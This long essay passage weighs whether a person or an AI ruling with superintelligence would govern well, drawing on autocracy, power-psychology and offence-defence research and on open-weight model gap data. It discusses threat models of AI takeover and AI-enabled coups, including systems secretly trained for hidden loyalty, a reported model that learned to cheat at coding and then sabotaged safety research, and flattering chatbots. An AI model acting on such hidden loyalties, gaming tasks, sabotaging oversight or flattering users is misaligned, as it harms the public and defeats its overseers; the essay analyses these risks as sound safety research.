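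This means that an autocrat's personal qualities matter a great deal, for better or worse, but it doesn't show which is more common. Stephanie Rizio and Ahmed Skali examined this in 2020 using data on 133 countries from 1858 to 2010. They found that autocrats whose countries did unusually badly appeared significantly more often than chance would predict, while those whose countries grew unusually fast appeared only about as often as chance would predict. In the fast-growing countries, growth had usually been good before the autocrat took over. William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what the leader contributed, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting particular leaders with high growth.

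Economic growth is only one part of a good life, and a ruler can enrich a country while imprisoning many of its people. Herd could also attribute the bad results to incompetence, which the superintelligence in his scenario would fix. The findings count much more against the idea that strong rulers have historically been good for their countries than against Herd's argument.

Research on mass killing is more direct evidence about the power differential. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated in 1995 that governments and other groups had murdered nearly 170 million people between 1900 and 1987. He found that the concentration of power in a regime was the best predictor of the killing, followed by involvement in war or rebellion. Poverty, education and ethnic diversity were weaker predictors. Critics object that his totals rely on published estimates of very uneven quality. He also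 raised his estimate for colonial rule after re-examining the Congo. This weakens the contrast between democracies and regimes with more concentrated power, because several colonial powers were fairly democratic at home.

In 2003, Barbara Harff examined a narrower sample of 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 of which led to genocide or political mass murder. Such killing was about three and a half times as likely under autocratic governments as under democratic ones. An exclusionary ideology and a history of earlier genocide also raised the risk. Because every case in her sample began with an upheaval, her result does not cover autocrats who are never challenged.

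Matthew Krain, however, reported in 1997 that civil war predicted the start of mass killing better than the concentration of power did. Benjamin Valentino, Paul Huth and Dylan Balch-Lindsay, who studied wars between 1945 and 2000, found that governments were especially likely to kill civilians on a large scale when facing strong guerrilla movements with popular support. On this evidence, the most dangerous ruler is one who can kill with impunity and also feels threatened. cousin_it is right that impunity matters, and Herd is right that rulers with overwhelming power would face fewer real threats.

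### Rulers who were afraid, mortal and dependent

No ruler in these studies was safe. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans found that roughly four in ten autocrats suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office, compared with fewer than one in ten democratic leaders. Herd takes this as a reason to discount the whole record, because people who could be executed will do things they would not do if they were safe.

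A few careers seem to support his view. Octavian had hundreds of his enemies killed on the way to power, but as the emperor Augustus, with no serious rivals left, he was much milder. But a ruler's sense of danger may not match the actual threat. By 1937 Joseph Stalin had defeated every rival in his party, and in the next two years his police shot nearly 700,000 people. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk explains this largely by Stalin's fear of hidden traitors in a coming war. A superintelligence could truthfully tell such a ruler that nobody was plotting against him, but that would reassure him only if he believed it.

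Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden found that the longer dictators stayed in office, the slower growth was and the worse institutions were. This is partial evidence that rulers don't become better as they settle in. But these men were ageing, surrounded by flatterers and still afraid of coups, so we can't infer from their decline how a healthy and invulnerable ruler with honest advice would change.

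All of these rulers also needed other people. Even Stalin needed guards to make arrests, clerks to type the lists and soldiers who would not turn on him. This dependence limited what rulers could do, but it also gave them reasons to terrorise the people they relied on. Machines that did all the work would remove both effects, and we cannot learn from archives whether these rulers would have behaved better or worse without that dependence.

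By contrast, the record on mortality consistently suggests that an autocrat's death helps to end bad rule. A later study by Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones and found that a country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy when an autocrat was killed than when he survived. Natural deaths have ended many bad policies too. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and before the end of the month his former subordinates announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners.

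## What psychology shows about people with power

Most autocrats had to fight for their positions, so it's hard to tell from their record whether power made them cruel or cruel people were better at winning it. Psychologists can separate these explanations. If they pick leaders by lottery, any systematic difference between leaders and followers must come from having power. They can also follow people for years to see who wants power and who gets it. But the power in the experiments is tiny and seldom lasts longer than an afternoon.

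### What power does to the people who hold it

In 1972 David Kipnis published an experiment in which students supervised what they believed were workers in another room. Every student saw the same made-up record of the workers' output. Some students could raise or cut wages and fire workers, while the rest had to rely on persuasion. Those with more power tried more often to influence the workers, had a lower opinion of their performance and were less interested in meeting them.

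Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the best-known theory of such effects in 2003. Powerful people have more resources and fewer people can punish them, so they notice rewards more than threats, feel better and act on their impulses. Powerless people watch for threats and hold back. One illustration was an unpublished experiment in which one student in each group of three was randomly chosen to score the other two. When a plate of cookies arrived, the scorer was more likely than the other two to take a second one and to chew with an open mouth.

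On this theory, power mostly frees people to do what they already wanted. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) therefore suggest in *Interpersonal Power* that whether power does good or harm may depend on the individual who holds it.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue, Margolis and colleagues, 2012) tested whether the effect of power depends on moral identity, which is how important being moral is to someone's self-image. About a hundred students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning a cash prize, but if the group took too many, nobody would win. Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whatever their moral identity. Among those who had written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5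 points and those with a strong one took about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two less encouraging studies, in which leaders decided alone how much real money they and their followers would earn. Some options gave the leader more but reduced the group's total. According to Government Executive (2014), the participants came from a Swiss university and leaders were chosen at random. In the first study, with 478 people, leaders made more of these antisocial choices when they had more followers or more options. The second study, with 240 people, followed leaders over time. Those who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power".

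The two results may conflict less than they seem to. DeCelles and colleagues had people recall having power, which changed how they felt but gave them no new way to take money. The Swiss leaders had a real opportunity to take money in every round. Good character may restrain people more when they briefly feel powerful than when they are repeatedly tempted.

*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) examines how leaders justify themselves. Leaders in the study had either one or three followers, and could choose from either three or four ways to split money. Those with three followers reasoned about moral problems in a less principled way, while those with four options behaved more selfishly. Just two more followers affected moral reasoning, which raises the question of how power over billions of people would affect it.

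Power may also make people surer of themselves. Wiltermuth and Flynn (2013), in *Power, Moral Clarity, and Punishment in the Workplace*, argue that feeling powerful makes moral questions seem less ambiguous, which can lead people to punish wrongdoers more severely. This effect would make it harder for a ruler like Marta to doubt her own judgement, which she needs to do. But Joshi and Fast (2013) found in three experiments that people identify more with a role when it carries power, and that people with power in a group came to define themselves through the group. So it may matter whether a ruler thinks of the job as owning the world or looking after it.

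Few of these findings have had a large independent test, and the most famous finding in the field failed one. In 2010 Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported, from an experiment with 42 participants, that standing in an expansive "power pose" raised testosterone, lowered the stress hormone cortisol and made people take more risks. Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with 200 participants and found that the pose made people feel more powerful but had none of the other effects. Carney has since said she no longer believes in those other effects.

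The evidence is stronger that leaders take more when they have more ways to take it, because both sets of experiments with real money found this. I would put less weight on the testosterone findings. The Swiss leaders behaved worst when they had both high power and high testosterone, and Mead et al. (2018) predicted that power would also increase narcissism most in people with high testosterone. *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018) reports that the hormone was associated with entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. But claims about testosterone have a poor record. For example, Amos Nadler and colleagues gave the hormone or a placebo to more than 600 men and did not replicate an early finding that it reduces empathy.

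### Whether the rich are more selfish

Money is a kind of power that people hold for decades, so studies of the rich offer some evidence about power that lasts longer than an experiment. In 2012 Paul Piff and colleagues reported that people of higher social class behave less ethically. In one of their studies, observers at a Californian junction saw drivers of expensive cars cut off other drivers more often. The finding became famous, but later research has cast doubt on it. Martin Korndörfer and colleagues used large surveys from Germany, the United States and other countries and found that people of higher class were, if anything, more likely to give to charity, volunteer and help strangers. Angelos Stamos and colleagues ran two preregistered replications of Piff's earlier work on class and generosity and also found no sign that the poor give more.

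James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop put envelopes addressed to somebody else through the doors of rich and poor households in a Dutch city. Each envelope visibly contained either cash or a payment slip that was useless to the finder. The households didn't know they were in an experiment, and they could keep the money with almost no risk. Rich households returned far more of the envelopes, but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how badly poor households needed cash and for the strain of being short of it. They concluded that rich and poor households cared about others to the same degree, and that the rich returned more envelopes because they had more money.

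This fits the idea that people behave better when decency requires little sacrifice. An experiment by Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy with Dutch millionaires fits it too. The millionaires gave more to a poor stranger who had to accept whatever they offered than to one who could veto the split, and they gave more than other groups had in similar games. But a hundred euros means little to a millionaire, so a small gift is weak evidence of what he would do with his whole fortune. Dutch millionaires also live under the same laws as everyone else and can do little to a stranger except give or withhold money.

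### Who wants power and who gets it

Even if power didn't change people, the wrong people might seek it. Who seeks it seems to depend largely on what the position offers. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked students in India to roll dice in private and paid them according to the scores they reported. Those who reported suspiciously high scores were more likely to want a government job. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar test in Denmark, where officials have few chances to take bribes, honest students were more likely to prefer public service. A chance at unlimited and unaccountable power presumably resembles the Indian case more than the Danish one, though it might also attract people who want to stop somebody worse from getting it.

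The traits that cause most concern are narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, which 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* calls the "dark tetrad". How common they are depends on how strictly one defines them. A 2021 review by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues estimated the rate of psychopathy among adults at 4.5% across all measures, but at 1.2% using the clinical checklist most specialists prefer. Estimates of narcissistic personality disorder range from under 1% to about 6%. Sadism has no accepted diagnosis, so there is no comparable figure for it.

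Mild sadism is fairly easy to find. Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered volunteers a choice of unpleasant jobs, including cleaning toilets and dropping live bugs into what looked like a grinder. A hidden barrier protected the bugs. About a quarter of the volunteers chose to grind bugs, and they scored highest on a questionnaire about sadism. In a second experiment, sadistic people were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. This is some evidence against the view that people are cruel only when they gain something else from it.

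The best evidence suggests that such traits make little difference to whether people gain power at work. Cameron Anderson and colleagues measured students' personalities and, about fourteen years later, how much power they had in their workplaces. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had risen no further than others. Their aggression helped them, but they lost allies by being ungenerous, and the two effects cancelled out. Herd similarly says that people often gain power by seeming trustworthy. But Anderson's result also means that these workplaces did not screen out disagreeable people.

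Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined 92 samples and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. Even a small correlation can matter among the most powerful people. Suppose psychopathy and whatever helps people become leaders both follow bell curves with this correlation. Someone who is one in a million on the second would then have about a 2.3% chance of being in the top 1% for psychopathy. If the correlation were 0.3, the chance would be about 17%.

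We can learn little about which of these figures applies to someone who would seize a country by studying people who compete for promotion in a company. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared experts' ratings of autocrats with ratings of other politicians, and found that the autocrats were rated less agreeable and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts knew what the autocrats had done in office, so their ratings may partly measure the effects of power, or just the reputation that comes with it.

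Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits contributed to some of the worst catastrophes in history, and that advanced technology would let such people do lasting damage. They propose, among other things, developing better measures of malevolence. Questionnaires are of little use because an ambitious psychopath can tell which answers to give. A reliable test would make it possible to keep some people out of positions of power, but it would also give a great deal of power to whoever ran it.

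### Herd's case that secure power purifies

Herd accepts that the powerful have somewhat worse temperaments than average. He disagrees with the pessimists mainly about what happens to people once they have power. He thinks the saying that power corrupts is accurate about history but wrong about the cause, and that secure power "probably purifies".

He first argues that most people's ethics are flexible and depend heavily on their circumstances. Past rulers had reason to fear their rivals, and he thinks the danger made them worse. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be the first in history to be safe, so nothing would trigger his defensive instincts. Being generous would also be very easy, since he would only have to tell the AI to make people's lives better and then choose among its suggestions.

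Herd then argues that the ruler's character would change as well as his behaviour. People's characters change more than they expect, and this claim has good support. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people and found that at every age they thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years and would change little in the next ten. The ruler would have centuries to change. He would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd thinks he would almost certainly ask the AI whether they had a point. Herd expects that most people would end up wanting others to be free and happy while keeping a large share of resources for their own projects, which he calls "roughly libertarian utilitarianism".

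Herd estimates a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good results, but stresses that this is very uncertain. He calls a future "good" if the people living in it and many of today's more thoughtful people would approve of it, and he counts a world locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy. Many of these futures might score close to zero on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, and Herd grants that they could be a moral tragedy compared with the best outcome.

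A few experiments support the idea that powerful people behave worse when they feel threatened. Jon Maner and Nicole Mead found that leaders who liked dominating others withheld useful information from their own group, but mainly when they could lose their position. Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found that powerful people were more aggressive when they felt incompetent, and that boosting their self-esteem removed the effect. These studies were small, and no laboratory experiment can test how people would behave if they were secure for a century.

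The evidence about how leaders change over time is less favourable to Herd. Honesty had less influence on the Swiss leaders as they made repeated decisions, although nobody could remove them or take revenge. Herd could reasonably answer that they were students who wanted the money, and that a ruler with a galaxy would not need anyone's wages. But then his prediction depends on abundance at least as much as on safety.

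### Why a safe ruler might not improve

Herd's readers on LessWrong raised several objections to the idea that comfort would make a ruler better, including that moral progress often comes from hardship and unpleasant feelings, which people seldom seek out. Discontented people usually try entertainment first and do the hard work of improving themselves only when distraction stops working, but a superintelligence could supply a ruler with distractions that never stop working.

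Herd thinks that somebody who lived for ever would probably choose something wiser eventually. But the ruler might first make a choice that prevents this. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that he asks the AI to help him become a better person, and a 3% chance that he asks for a change, such as permanent contentment, that leaves him never wanting to become better. One of these will eventually happen, and about three times out of four the second will happen first. If both chances were ten times smaller, it would take longer, but the odds of each outcome would be about the same.

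The same reader asked Herd to imagine that the ruler is three years old. The child gets whatever it asks for and faces only the difficulties it requests. Even its brain matures only if it asks for that. Hardly anyone would expect this child to grow into the best version of itself. The comparison suggests that people mature partly because they don't always get what they want. It doesn't show that an adult ruler would turn out badly, because he has already done the growing up that the child would miss.

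In reply, Herd fell back on an argument that doesn't require a ruler's values to improve. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, he wrote, so a ruler's order to make life better for people would be enough. This argument is simpler than the one about purification and probably stronger, but it offers less hope if the ruler starts out bad.

Flattery is another difficulty. Herd doubts that a ruler could fool himself by ordering his AI to soften the truth, but he concedes in a footnote that leaders collect flatterers, persist in bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that they may therefore order the AI to flatter them. Chatbot users already find such flattery attractive. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with some 1,600 participants, those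 who talked to a flattering model about a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering model as better and trusted it more.

An honest AI would still influence the ruler by choosing what to bring up. It could truthfully tell him that he contradicted himself yesterday and ask whether he would like to work out what he really believes, or truthfully tell him that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism or joined a church. The end point Herd expects might then depend more on the people who trained the AI than on human nature.

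Abundance also doesn't end rivalry over status, because only one person can be the most admired. In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half of the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. One reader pointed out to Herd that many people who are physically safe today still worry constantly about what others think of them, and that a dictator might try to control the culture to protect his reputation. Herd agreed this was a good point, but thought the stress hardly compares with fear of torture. He added that the easiest way for a ruler to be popular is to give people what they want.

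That is the easiest way for a ruler who can't alter his subjects' minds. Herd says a ruler could have the AI make everyone admire him and that this needn't be very harmful in itself, though Herd doubts that forced admiration would satisfy anyone. Many people would consider it a terrible future if a ruler engineered his subjects' feelings towards him, however pleasant those feelings were.

### Cheap kindness and cheap cruelty

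The strongest part of Herd's case is that even a slightly kind person would do an enormous amount of good if it required no sacrifice. cousin_it objects that some people also have a small urge to dominate others, and if power lets them act on their kindness without sacrifice, it lets them act on that urge too.

They disagree about how motives combine. Herd weighs a person's empathy against their sadism and expects the stronger to decide how they treat people. That works if the ruler has to treat everybody the same way. But he could be kind to some people and cruel to others, as a man may be good to his friends and vicious to his wife. Suppose he is almost entirely benevolent and gives 99.99% of ten billion people wonderful lives. He could still subject the remaining million to what sadism he has, for as long as technology can keep them alive. On moral views that set no limit on how bad a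 life can be, their suffering might outweigh a great deal of the good in the other lives.

cousin_it expects something similar when several people share the power. Some would run charitable reserves for the powerless and others would not, and nobody would let the powerless choose where they lived.

Herd's claim that ethics are flexible can also support the opposite conclusion. If people who behave badly because they are in danger should stop once they are safe, then people who behave well because they need others' approval should stop once they no longer need it. Some LessWrong contributors argue that altruism is largely a pretence kept up for approval, so power reveals what people are like rather than changing them. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh tested what people do when nobody can blame them. Paired players could destroy some of each other's money but gained nothing by doing so.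 They chose to destroy it in almost 40% of decisions when chance might also have destroyed it, so that victims couldn't tell who was responsible, and in fewer than 10% when victims could tell.

The Dutch households that returned a stranger's cash also had nobody watching them. Both findings are probably true of some people, and we can't tell from a population average which kind of person would be in charge.

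### Whether an AI would be a better usurper

In January 2025, Davidson compared a human ruler who has an obedient AI with an AI ruling on its own. Supposing that one of them had taken over the world, he leaned towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. He described this as a rough note and was not confident in it.

His first reason was that current AI systems are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He thought this was because evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from it during their lives, while developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI systems. Developers can also watch a system far more closely than a parent can watch a child.

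But an average AI wouldn't seize the world, and neither would an average person, so Davidson asked what we should expect of those that do. AI usurpers could have worse values than human ones even if we expect AIs to have better values on average, because we are much less sure about AI values. Suppose we score values so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and we expect AI systems to average 1, with a standard deviation of 3 to reflect our greater uncertainty. If only agents scoring below −1 would seize power, the average human usurper would score about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8.

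Davidson thought this calculation was too pessimistic about AI, because whether an agent seizes power depends largely on whether it respects laws and other people's rights, and only partly on its ultimate goals. An AI that took over would have escaped its developers' control, but it might still have learned most of the values they tried to teach it. A human who seized power would probably be self-obsessed and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson considered these traits less likely in an AI.

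One reader replied to Davidson's essay on LessWrong that he was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, because the difficulty affects both how likely an AI is to take over and how bad its values would be if it did. This reader expected developers to rely increasingly on rewarding results, which would make alignment harder. Davidson had also worried that a system that learns mostly from completing tasks might care about little besides efficiency. The later experiment in which a model learned to cheat at programming and then tried to sabotage safety research gives this worry some support. Another reader objected that a chatbot's kindness is a role it has learned to play, and that nobody knows how it would act if it no longer needed anyone's approval, though the same could be said of a politician.

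The most common reply was that AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction. Hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want, including love and obedience, requires other people. A sceptic answered that this protects us less than it seems. Hitler needed other Germans to cooperate, and if machines could have replaced them, he might have killed nearly everyone. A dictator might also find artificial companions funnier, more attractive and more loyal than human ones. The first reader still thought extinction was far worse than a brutal regime, because a regime might one day change.

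Someone else suggested that dictators care mostly about what is near them, so even a cruel one might ruin only his surroundings and leave distant galaxies to flourish. Others found this far too hopeful, because many people have strong and ugly opinions about how strangers should live, and a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might send machines to collect all the energy he could reach.

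Much of the disagreement comes from comparing an empty future with one that could be good or terrible. Suppose an AI takeover would produce nothing of value, a score of 0, while a human takeover has a 90% chance of a future worth 0.3 and a 10% chance of a terrible one. The human takeover has the higher expected value unless the terrible future scores below −2.7. If the chance of a terrible future is only 1%, it would have to score below about −30. Anyone who thinks suffering could be that much worse than extinction has reason to prefer the AI takeover. One reader said that death would be better than life under some people.

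How people gain power also affects how likely they are to abuse it. Another reader pointed out that if a laboratory fails to protect its most capable model, it will end up with whoever is willing and able to steal it. An elected government might also abuse the model, but a thief has already shown that he will break the rules to get it.

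## Whether the balance of power limits the damage one actor can do

How much harm someone can do by seizing or stealing a powerful AI depends on how much other people can prevent. Until now, other people have been able to prevent a good deal, because even the most feared rulers needed workers to produce what they spent, soldiers to carry out their threats and officials to run the state. Rivals and the rulers' own deaths also limited the harm they could do.

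### What holds powerful people back today

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways in which people keep economies and governments working for them. Some of this control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. Much more of it is a by-product of people being needed. Workers have received around 60% of US income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, so firms mostly make what people want without being ordered to. A state that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and willing recruits also has reason to build schools and grant rights.

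Soldiers restrain rulers more directly, because they can refuse to fire. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government, but commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Moscow building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days. But one refusal is not always enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers carried out the order.

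### How AI could remove these limits

If machines did most of the work, they would also produce most of the tax revenue, and a government could neglect its people without becoming poorer, as some oil states already can. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and break it up before it could put pressure on the state. Armed machines would also follow orders to fire unless somebody had built them to refuse.

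*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways someone might use this to seize a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. An engineer or executive could secretly train a system to serve him, and if that system helped to build its successors, the hidden loyalty might spread to the machines that armies use. Or the head of an AI company could keep its most capable system for himself and set a vast number of copies to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy. None of these people would have to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

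Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, whoever gives the order. They also want outside auditors to check those systems for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the best systems. Machines that reliably refused unlawful orders might protect people better than human soldiers do, since nobody could frighten or bribe them. But such machines would not count as obedient AI, and the people who would have to insist on building them include the heads of state and company bosses they are meant to restrain.

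Death might also stop being a restraint, because AI could lengthen a ruler's life or keep pursuing his goals after he dies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that machines could preserve a detailed record of someone's goals almost indefinitely, by keeping many copies and correcting any errors, and could go on enforcing those goals. Machines of this kind would have kept enforcing Stalin's policies, which his subordinates began to undo within weeks of his death.

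### Whether a small actor could threaten everyone

One response is to let many people have powerful AI, so that nobody can dominate the rest. The usual objection is that one of them would use it to do enormous harm. cousin_it thinks this objection overlooks that the power needed to threaten the world will rise as defences improve. A weapon that would overwhelm today's defences will have to face those that exist when somebody builds it. By then the defenders will have AI too, and governments will have the most. He expects catastrophic terrorism to stay out of reach of small groups, who would use their AI for self-reliance and modest resistance to the powerful.

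He also denies that mass killing is becoming easier for small groups. Building nuclear weapons still takes a powerful country, and powerful countries could kill a large share of the world's people long before nuclear weapons existed, as the Mongols did. He concedes that someone might discover a weapon with no defence, but he thinks rulers whom nobody can resist are a much more certain danger.

Herd answers that a rifle gives its owner a small, fixed amount of force, whereas an AI that can invent weapons or improve itself could give its owner far more power next year than it does today. Defenders would have to win in every kind of conflict, including kinds nobody has thought of yet, while an attacker would need to win in only one. The alternative is to stop dangerous projects before they finish, which would require watching people ever more closely as computers and factories became smaller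 and more efficient. Whoever did the watching would have the sort of power that spreading AI was supposed to prevent. Relying on a government with stronger AI to stop attackers has the same drawback, since the government could use that AI against anyone.

Bostrom gave the general form of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population. In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop small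 groups from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and no global authority can solve the worst problems of cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that at least a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

An example with invented numbers shows why a few such people matter. Suppose that a million people could each build a devastating weapon, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying to use it each year. Somebody would then try in about 63% of years. Even if defences stopped 99% of the attempts, there would be roughly a 63% chance that at least one got through within a century. That level of defence would be excellent if each success did only local damage, but cousin_it's defences have to be almost perfect if a single success would be a global catastrophe.

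Bostrom does not claim to know that his hypothesis is true, and it covers more than small groups. Some of his black balls would give great powers a strong reason to strike each other first, which watching private citizens would not prevent. To deal with small groups, he imagines everyone wearing a device that constantly sends sound and video to be checked by machines and officials, at a cost of roughly 1% of the world's output. He acknowledges that a tyrant could use such a system. Herd mentions a possible system, not yet built, in which control of the surveillance is shared and AI systems that anyone can inspect answer questions about security while keeping everything else private.

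The two debaters are closer on present policy than their arguments suggest. Herd thinks that today's open models, and perhaps the next generation, probably make the world safer by spreading power. He would restrict AI only when it came close to being able to take over, invent superweapons or quickly build a more capable successor, though it may be hard to tell when AI has reached that point.

### How offence and defence scale

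cousin_it assumes that better technology helps defenders at least as much as attackers. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. If two countries have very few troops, most of the border between them is unguarded, and giving both sides more troops helps the invader to exploit the gaps. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further troops help the defender more.

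They suggest that the search for software flaws may follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and better tools raise each side's chance $p$ of finding any particular one. If the two sides search independently and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker can expect to have $100\,p(1-p)$ usable flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws the attacker can use, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
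|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

As both sides' tools improve, the program becomes less secure until each side finds half the flaws, and more secure after that. But an attacker who needs only one flaw will probably have one even when both sides find 99% of them. Who has the better tools also matters a lot. If the defender finds 99% of the program's 100 flaws and the attacker finds 90%, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average. If they swap tools, the attacker has 9.9.

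This supports cousin_it's expectation for software, at least in the long run, although the example assumes that the defender repairs flaws at once and adds no new ones. It's less clear that the same pattern holds elsewhere. Nobody can update human bodies or replace a city's buildings as quickly as a company can update a program. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not claim that every conflict follows the pattern, and Herd's argument needs only one exception. Even where defence eventually wins, the world would have to get through the period when attackers have the advantage.

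### How far apart AI systems are

Small groups will mostly depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The most capable models are closed, meaning people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the two on an index that combines many tests. From January to late May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed one. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed one was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the gap grew to six months. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests that are not public, and companies do not always release their best closed models.

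The gap in hacking ability is similar. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two leading Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models four months older. On a long simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected target.

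Newer figures are mixed. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, a later open model, six to seven months behind on hacking. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found another Chinese open model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models, though ahead of GLM-5.2. On general ability, Mozilla, a non-profit that campaigns for open models, estimated a gap of 4.4 months in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla used data from METR, a research non-profit that measures how long a task each model can complete. It calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

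Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap for Chinese models could grow to nine months, partly because the United States has tightened access to advanced chips and American companies have made it harder to train rival models on their models' output. But *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The two sources disagree less than they seem to, because when a closed model makes a sudden leap, the difference in scores widens immediately, but the lag in time grows by only one day per day.

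Someone working alone is further behind than these figures suggest. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the index Mozilla used, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Mozilla's recommended set-up for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips. But renting computers is cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at the long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models. Renting at least gives the computers' owner a chance to notice what the renter is doing.

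For a would-be ruler, the gap between the leading developers matters more. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about three points apart, within the margin of error, while open models trailed the leader by an average of eight points. This is some evidence that no company was far ahead. But the scores only cover models that outsiders can test, and a company planning to use its best system against everyone else would be unlikely to submit it to a public ranking.

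### When a lead of months is decisive

A four-month lead matters more the faster AI is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, the leader is twice as capable as the follower. If AI systems took over AI research and cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would make the leader 16 times as capable. With a doubling time of one week, the ratio would be more than 100,000. Progress may never be that fast, since experiments and new chips take time. But a four-month lead that is harmless today could become decisive if progress speeds up.

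The leader must also turn better AI into power over its rivals before they catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was enormous, and few Americans wanted another war. A superintelligence could plan faster than any general staff but would still need time to build factories and robots. Attacks on computer systems could be much quicker. Existing nuclear weapons would also deter a leader who was not sure of disabling all of them, which is why Herd thinks the United States and China might stay roughly level for a while. Otherwise he expects the leader to sabotage its rivals, probably on the advice of its own AI.

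A balance of power between countries does little to protect the people inside them. A head of state who wants absolute power at home has to overcome his own courts, opponents and army. He may not have to overcome other countries, because their governments may decide that protecting his subjects is not worth a war. North Korea's rulers have stayed in power for decades beside much stronger neighbours. So rivalry between countries might stop any one person from ruling the world and still leave billions of people under rulers they can never remove.

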